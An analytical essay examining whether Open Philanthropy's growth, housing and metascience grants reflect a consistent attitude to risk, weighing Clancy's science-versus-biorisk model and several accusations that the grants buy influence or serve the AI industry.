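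Clancy's model compares a world in which science continues as usual with one in which it stops for a year. The pause leaves people somewhat poorer and less healthy later on than they would otherwise be. It also delays by a year what he calls the "time of perils", when small groups become able to make viruses deadlier than any in nature.

Clancy explains the balance with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. In his example, the time of perils adds a yearly risk of death, *d*. Starting it one year earlier exposes both descendants to that risk for an extra year, an expected loss of 2*d* lifetimes of wellbeing. Because science takes a long time to produce benefits, only the grandchild gains from the extra year of research. The grandchild's lifetime wellbeing rises by about 0.386%, with 0.125% from higher income and 0.261% from better health. The gain equals the loss when 2*d* is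 0.386%, so *d* is about 0.19% a year. Clancy's fuller models give a slightly lower figure, around 0.13% to 0.15%.

He then compared this with forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated existential risks. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were subject experts. The superforecasters' answers imply an added yearly risk of death of about 0.002%, and the experts' answers imply about 0.04%. Both are well below the break-even level, so the benefits of science clearly outweigh its risks if one leaves extinction aside.

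Including extinction risk changes the result. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of about 0.023% during the time of perils, roughly 140 times the superforecasters' figure. If the experts are right, faster science does more harm than good if humanity's long-run future is valued at more than 100 to 500 years of the world's present wellbeing. That threshold rises to between 20,000 and 100,000 years if the superforecasters are right.

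Clancy gives the superforecasters a three in four chance of being closer to the truth. One of his reasons is that the participants most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of asteroid strikes and other natural disasters, which looks like general pessimism. He also gives a 50% chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, so that slowing science would not help, and a 50% chance that faster science would get humanity through the danger sooner. That leaves about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

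Clancy declines to multiply this 6% by the size of the possible loss, because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. A 6% chance of facing the experts' extinction risk is about a sixteenth of that risk. That would put the threshold at roughly 2,000 to 10,000 years of present wellbeing, without counting the possibility that faster science makes people safer. Anyone who expects civilisation to flourish for longer than that still has a reason to hesitate about faster science. Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with exceptions for unusually dangerous research.

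Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team disagreed with him and thought the forecasts he used badly underestimated biological risks in the coming decades. Berger and Oehlsen call this view "unusually plausible", given the team's expertise and evidence that has appeared since the tournament, and they see no principled reason to set extreme risks aside. They settled the matter with a rule that about 20% of the metascience portfolio goes to work that also helps biosecurity, even if it is not the best possible biosecurity work. They believe this is enough to make the whole portfolio reduce biological risk on balance.

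That could be a serious concession or a token one, depending on what the 20% achieves. If each dollar in the other 80% added one unit of risk, each dollar in the 20% would have to remove at least four units to offset it. Berger and Oehlsen give no calculation of this. Clancy's model suggests that the 20% has to fund work aimed directly at the danger. In the model, a programme that speeds up science by a year lowers extinction risk overall only if it also cuts the yearly risk by about 2%, and he estimates that a typical year of general scientific improvement would cut it by only 0.26%. But many metascience grants, such as those for replicating social science, have little to do with dangerous biology, so there may be less risk to offset.

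The rule is a real constraint, since a fifth of the budget has to serve a second purpose. It also shows that Open Philanthropy's caution extends beyond AI to another technology that it thinks could kill on a global scale, as we would expect if the organisation applied a consistent principle. But Open Philanthropy gives up some growth for safety, while aiming to give up no biosecurity across the portfolio as a whole. The individual grants are better evidence against safetyism, because Open Philanthropy makes some of them even though they may raise biological risk.

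### Permits for homes and licences for AI

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks critics have chosen the wrong complaint. In her AI Frontiers essay, she says the AI safety advocates she knows are enthusiastic early adopters of technology who like long-shot bets, so neither "anti-technology" nor "safetyist" fits them. Drawing on a 1998 book by Virginia Postrel, she instead contrasts dynamism, which relies on open experiment and competition, with stasis, which relies on central control. She says some AI safety policies favor stasis, including the preference for fewer leading AI projects, efforts to keep powerful models out of most people's hands, and a short-lived push in 2023 to license the training of the most advanced models.

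This criticism is awkward for Open Philanthropy because its housing grantees fight rules that require permission to build. An organisation that wants fewer permit requirements for apartments and new ones for AI needs to explain why it treats them differently. Export controls on chips, which one of its AI grantmakers has listed as arguable progress, also limit who may experiment.

The usual argument for treating AI as an exception is that a bad building harms the people in and around it, and its owner can repair it or pull it down, whereas a sufficiently bad AI system might harm everyone permanently. Toner accepts much of this. She says open experiment is no use to people who are dead or powerless, but a solution that concentrated power in a few hands would also be a failure. She prefers transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside audits and technologies that defend against other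 technologies. She also values open models, with some precaution before developers release the most advanced ones. Open Philanthropy's technical safety research is consistent with these preferences but a licensing campaign would not be, so her criticism applies to particular policy grants and does not apply to most of the research funding.

### Growth as a source of risk

Some people who worry about catastrophe think the organisation is not cautious enough. *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA* describes a common view among effective altruists that advocates of progress promote growth too indiscriminately, partly because growth might be risky and AI will probably speed it up anyway. People who hold this view would object to the pro-growth grants themselves.

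Open Philanthropy's own reasoning gives this some support. It counts extra innovation in dense cities as a benefit of new housing, and in the San Francisco Bay Area some of that innovation will be in AI. *The Enemies of Progress* criticizes energy permitting for making it harder to train the next generation of models, and the Abundance and Growth Fund aims to make advanced energy easier to build.

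One answer comes from two economic models that Clancy reviews. In Charles Jones's model, as people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and care more about staying alive, so they put more of their resources into safety. Rising risk intolerance is therefore a sensible result of wealth in this model, whereas Hobart and Huber treat it as a cultural failure. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, growth can increase the danger in each year, but faster growth can still be safer overall if it makes society rich enough to spend heavily on protection sooner.

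That argument depends on the grants having time to take effect. New York's planners expect the City of Yes homes to be built over 15 years. If the most dangerous AI systems arrive much sooner, those homes will not speed them up much or make the country rich enough to control them. Immigration can have an effect sooner, because an engineer who gets a visa can start working on AI safety or a more powerful model within months. Berger and Oehlsen present the immigration grants as a way to capture AI's benefits, and do not estimate how much risk the grants might add.

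## Whether the growth grants serve to buy influence

A funder can apply a consistent rule and still have an ulterior purpose. Critics have suggested two such purposes for Open Philanthropy, often without distinguishing them. One is that the growth grants win goodwill for AI safety, or steer pro-growth groups towards its positions. The other is that Open Philanthropy serves the technology industry, where its founders made their money. Both would be forms of capture, in which a movement or public body comes to serve the interests of those who fund or lobby it. But the two are hard to reconcile, since a funder who persuades think tanks to support limits on AI is usually working against technology companies. Both could be true if some companies gain from the limits, which is roughly what Sacks has alleged about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

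### Grants to abundance and innovation groups

Only one small grant directly links the abundance movement to the AI programme. Open Philanthropy gave $10,000 to the Inclusive Abundance Initiative for the Abundance Conference, a gathering about scarcity in housing, energy and infrastructure, and lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI without explaining why. The AI staff may have wanted to make friends in the abundance movement, or the conference may have included sessions on AI. The sum is one twelve-thousandth of the Abundance and Growth Fund's $120 million, so it is weak evidence of why the fund exists.

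When Open Philanthropy launched the fund, several outside readers guessed at unstated motives. One suggested that the fund might win Open Philanthropy recognition from "other important parties", or that Moskovitz simply wanted the fund. Another, who called the idea speculation, thought the real aim might be to support a political alternative to President Trump. A third replied that Moskovitz already donates openly to Democrats and doesn't need a disguised route. None of the three suggested that the aim was to win over growth advocates on AI.

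The grants to two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, are more informative. The table's sources are Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress*, its page on its 2023 grants to that institute, its description of its first grant to the foundation, and Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
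| Institute for Progress | October 2021 | $2,215,000 | Innovation policy |
| Institute for Progress | 2023 | $9,341,660 | Innovation policy |
| Foundation for American Innovation | June 2023 | $552,500 | AI risk |
| Foundation for American Innovation | July 2024 | $423,500 | AI risk |

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, received $976,000 from Open Philanthropy for research and advocacy "intended to improve AI safety". These grants were openly meant to influence AI policy, not to promote growth, so defenders shouldn't cite them as evidence of enthusiasm for progress, and critics can't cite them as disguised AI advocacy. The grants don't seem to have bought lasting agreement. Open Philanthropy called the 2024 payment an "exit grant", and in 2025 the foundation published its favourable review of *Boom*, Hobart and Huber's attack on risk intolerance, though a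 single book review doesn't establish the foundation's policy on AI.

The Institute for Progress received far more, about $11.6 million, and its views on AI are closer to the funder's. *Preparing for Launch*, by the institute's staff, warns that dangerous AI capabilities will spread quickly and that too few projects use AI to build technologies that favour defence. It also seeks to capture AI's benefits and draws on progress studies for ideas. The institute's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that the government work on verification technology, including a fully verifiable data centre, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power. A funder worried about catastrophe would welcome most of this.

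Open Philanthropy might have steered the institute towards these positions, or chosen founders who already held them. The usual test is to compare the institute's views before and after the funding, but Open Philanthropy funded it when it was a new think tank, so there are almost no earlier views to compare.

The Institute for Progress accepts no money from corporations or foreign governments, and lists the Sloan and Smith Richardson foundations and Arnold Ventures among its other funders. The vast majority of its support is unrestricted, which makes it harder for any donor to dictate a particular project. But it also means that a grant from the innovation policy programme can pay for work on AI, so the programme label alone doesn't show how the money was spent.

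Staff also move between the two organisations. Watney managed the institute's work on AI, metascience and immigration before he took charge of Coefficient Giving's growth fund and its American AI policy grants. According to Coefficient Giving's announcement, Luke Muehlhauser, who had run those policy grants, helped recruit him. Watney says in the announcement that progress on almost any policy goal, "from AI to housing to energy to science", depends on more capable institutions.

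This arrangement makes it easier to steer grantees. A housing or science group that wants its grant renewed may hesitate to attack AI regulation if the same executive is responsible for both budgets, even if he never asks it to hold back. But the pro-growth side could also influence AI policy grants, because Coefficient Giving has put a founder of a pro-progress think tank in charge of those it makes in America. That appointment should reassure someone who fears that safetyists control those grants.

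### The "$43 billion machine"

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, made a much broader accusation in 2026. In a summary of its report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, the group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic, with Moskovitz at its centre. He says the network has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion, and that its political giving exceeds $611 million, 99.8% of it to Democrats.

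The pledges from Anthropic's seven co-founders make up about 86% of the large total attributed to the supposed machine. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* arrives at the same $37.8 billion for these pledges by assuming that each co-founder gives away 80% of their wealth. It uses a Forbes estimate that each owns about 1.8% of the company, which makes each pledge worth roughly $5.4 billion at the valuation of the time. The sum therefore depends on Anthropic's share price, and Coefficient Giving has no claim on the money.

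The $5.9 billion total for past spending is a poor measure of political influence. It includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, close to the organisation's own count of over $4 billion since 2014. Those grants paid for malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and zoning reform as well as AI safety. In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti told the press that the groups had spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", but his own summary puts political giving at about a tenth of that.

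The 99.8% figure is also described inconsistently. In the summary it covers the whole network's political giving, while in the press release it covers only donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees. Lydia Moynihan then reported the findings in the *New York Post*. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes her as counting AI safety organisations among the recipients of the $611 million and applying the 99.8% to candidates. These descriptions can't all be correct if they refer to the same money.

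Moynihan also quoted Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, on the dangers of "AI doomerism". Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* traces the group's backing to Leading the Future, a political fundraising committee that received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Pixel Envy complains that Moynihan did not mention the group's funders. Readers should have known about the funders' interest in the dispute, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

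A second *New York Post* article, *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists* (2026), calls progress studies and the abundance movement offshoots of effective altruism that spread after the Bankman-Fried scandal. But Open Philanthropy was already funding housing campaigns in 2015 and the Institute for Progress in 2021, before Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022. Effective altruist money did help these movements grow, but that doesn't make them a rebranding of effective altruism.

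Buzzetti's remaining points are that Moskovitz is a very large Democratic donor, having given $135 million by the Bull Moose Project's count, and that his foundation funds a great deal of AI policy work. These facts matter to American politics, but they don't show that anyone made a housing grant to promote AI safety.

### Congressional fellows and the AI companies

There is better evidence for the accusation that Open Philanthropy serves the industry, although most of it concerns AI grants. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation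 each had a Horizon fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

Politico also listed the ties to the companies as of 2023. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president.

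Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench a few companies because only they could afford to comply. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. He said that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and gave Open Philanthropy no equity, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy.

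Raji's worry is reasonable, since a licence can be expensive for a large company and still protect it from competitors. But the companies disagreed about whether licensing would help them. Altman urged Congress to adopt it, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it looked like "picking winners". If Open Philanthropy wanted licences for the sake of both companies, it was pursuing a policy one of them had publicly criticised.

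Horizon has since grown. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, and that Horizon has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Some of the fellows worked on export controls for advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped write the bill. Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and that the host offices direct the fellows' work.

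Open Philanthropy has also supported export controls directly. In May 2025 it funded an effort by the Institute for Security and Technology to strengthen their enforcement (*IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy*, 2025). These controls reduce American chipmakers' sales, so a funder serving the technology industry as a whole would be unlikely to support them. They are less of a problem for American AI developers, because they also hold back Chinese competitors.

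Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic may soon matter more than they did in 2023. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, describes the organisation as a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely channel for the wealth that the company's stock market listing will create. Berger told him that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has less at stake in the quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI than those companies do. That may well be true today, but the claim will be harder to defend if much of the organisation's money comes from people whose fortunes depend on Anthropic's share price.

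The growth grants are only loosely connected to the charge of buying influence. The organisation's grantees seek faster permits for power plants and more visas for engineers, both of which would help AI companies. But they would also help steelmakers and hospitals, and a donor who wanted to help Anthropic could find much quicker ways than reforming clinical trials.

### The leaked abundance pitch

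On the left, the Revolving Door Project, which scrutinises corporate influence on government, has criticised the abundance movement's donors more directly. In the group's *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025), director Jeff Hauser says that wealthy interests have given an old deregulatory agenda a fashionable new name. His colleague Henry Burke objects that abundance supporters share a stage with groups funded by technology billionaires, oil barons and supporters of President Trump. Sharing a stage is weak evidence about who decides what a group advocates, and neither man singles out Open Philanthropy.

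Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, another researcher there, reported more concrete details in The American Prospect's *New Documents Detail Nine-Figure, Silicon Valley–Funded Abundance Movement* (2026), an account of two leaked documents connected with the Abundance Network, a political organisation. The network's co-founder Zack Rosen, who also founded California YIMBY, had told potential donors that the wider movement had $260 million a year in funding. He attributed $120 million to the investor John Arnold, $100 million to Steve Ballmer, the former head of Microsoft, and $40 million to Moskovitz.

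Rosen confirmed that the documents were genuine but disputed his own total. He told Gyauch-Lewis that it was an estimate of committed capital, that Arnold's share was wrong, and that actual grants were "probably closer to $40M". He did not answer her questions about Moskovitz's or Ballmer's share.

The $40 million a year that the pitch attributes to Moskovitz is exactly the average for the whole Abundance and Growth Fund, but Good Ventures pledged only half of the fund. A likely explanation is that Rosen credited Moskovitz with money from Collison and the other donors. If so, Moskovitz's contribution through the fund is about $20 million a year. The American Prospect makes a smaller error when it puts the combined total for this fund and the Recoding America Fund at $64 million a year. The Recoding America Fund has $120 million to spend over six years, so the total is $60 million a year.

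The documents do show that parts of the movement rely heavily on technology fortunes. According to the pitch, Moskovitz, Collison, Mark Zuckerberg and the technology founder Ken Duda supply more than 80% of California YIMBY's funding. Rosen also called his network "the liberal answer to the tech elite joining the MAGA faction", which gives some support to the guess about a centre-left political purpose. But he was pitching his own organisation to wealthy Democrats as potential donors, and his motives needn't be Open Philanthropy's.

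Technology companies have an interest in housing reform too, because expensive homes force them to pay higher salaries in San Francisco. Nurses and shop workers share that interest. A housing campaign can therefore depend on technology donors for money without doing anything that other residents would object to. That dependence would matter if the interests of donors and renters diverged.

### Timing, stated reasons and independence

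Open Philanthropy probably did not begin its growth grants to win goodwill for AI safety. They began in 2015, eight years before Hobart and Huber's essay, when AI safety had few organised opponents to placate. That motive is harder to rule out for the expansion of March 2025, because by then the AI safety movement had powerful enemies and allies in the abundance movement would have been useful.

The same dates are weaker evidence against the charge that the grants serve the industry. The first housing grants came six years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, so that investment can't explain them. But in 2015 he was already running Asana, a technology company in San Francisco that, like other employers there, needed affordable homes for its employees.

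Open Philanthropy's stated reasons fit the innocent account of the growth grants. It says that it applies a cost-effectiveness bar to them and that they correct failures of markets and politics. For its current growth work, Coefficient Giving's *Abundance and Growth* adds that changes in the political environment have created an opening for policies that favour growth, but a funder looking for allies could give the same reason. The grants themselves are better evidence than the explanations. Local zoning campaigns are a slow and indirect way to win allies for AI safety. The grants for building the abundance and progress movements are more open to suspicion because they pay for relationships among policymakers, entrepreneurs and philanthropists, which a funder seeking goodwill would also want.

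In late 2024, Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy's AI grantees often disagree with each other and sometimes advocate nearly opposite policies. He said it had funded hundreds of people who reject major premises of its work on catastrophic risk, including some who doubt that AI poses such a risk at all. He also said that organisations it supports regularly propose rules that almost all the leading AI companies oppose. Although he had sat on Anthropic's board the year before, he called those companies' safety precautions inadequate. These statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that Open Philanthropy simply serves AI companies.

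But a funder can tolerate disagreement after making a grant and still be selective beforehand. In the discussion that followed, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, that Open Philanthropy recommended such work to other donors, and that it was shorter of promising proposals than of money. A critic in the discussion replied that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, so its preferences would discourage people from starting conservative groups. Muehlhauser rejected the 95% figure.

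Both men could be partly right. If people expect a refusal, they won't send proposals, and the funder will see a shortage of them. But the exchange was about AI policy, and Muehlhauser's examples of disagreement also came from AI grantees. To judge the growth grantees, it would help to know whether any of them campaigned against an AI rule that Open Philanthropy favoured and, if so, whether it kept its funding.

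### What a mixed motive would change

Open Philanthropy may like progress and also enjoy the goodwill that its growth grants bring. Most large donors have more than one motive. The defence uses the grants as evidence that Open Philanthropy favours progress, but they are weaker evidence if a wish for goodwill would have led it to make them anyway.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder who likes progress has an 80% chance of making such grants, and one who doesn't care about progress has a 10% chance. Seeing the grants then makes the odds that the funder likes progress eight times higher. If a desire for goodwill would raise the indifferent funder's chance to 40%, seeing the grants only doubles those odds, so they are still evidence in the funder's favour, but much weaker evidence.

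The motive for the grants doesn't change what they achieve. A family that moves into an apartment permitted by City of Yes benefits just as much if someone at Open Philanthropy also hoped to impress abundance advocates. But any goodwill the grants earned could have its own effects. If growth grants led think tanks to drop their opposition to restrictions on AI, and those restrictions then delayed useful systems, the delay would also be an effect of the grants.
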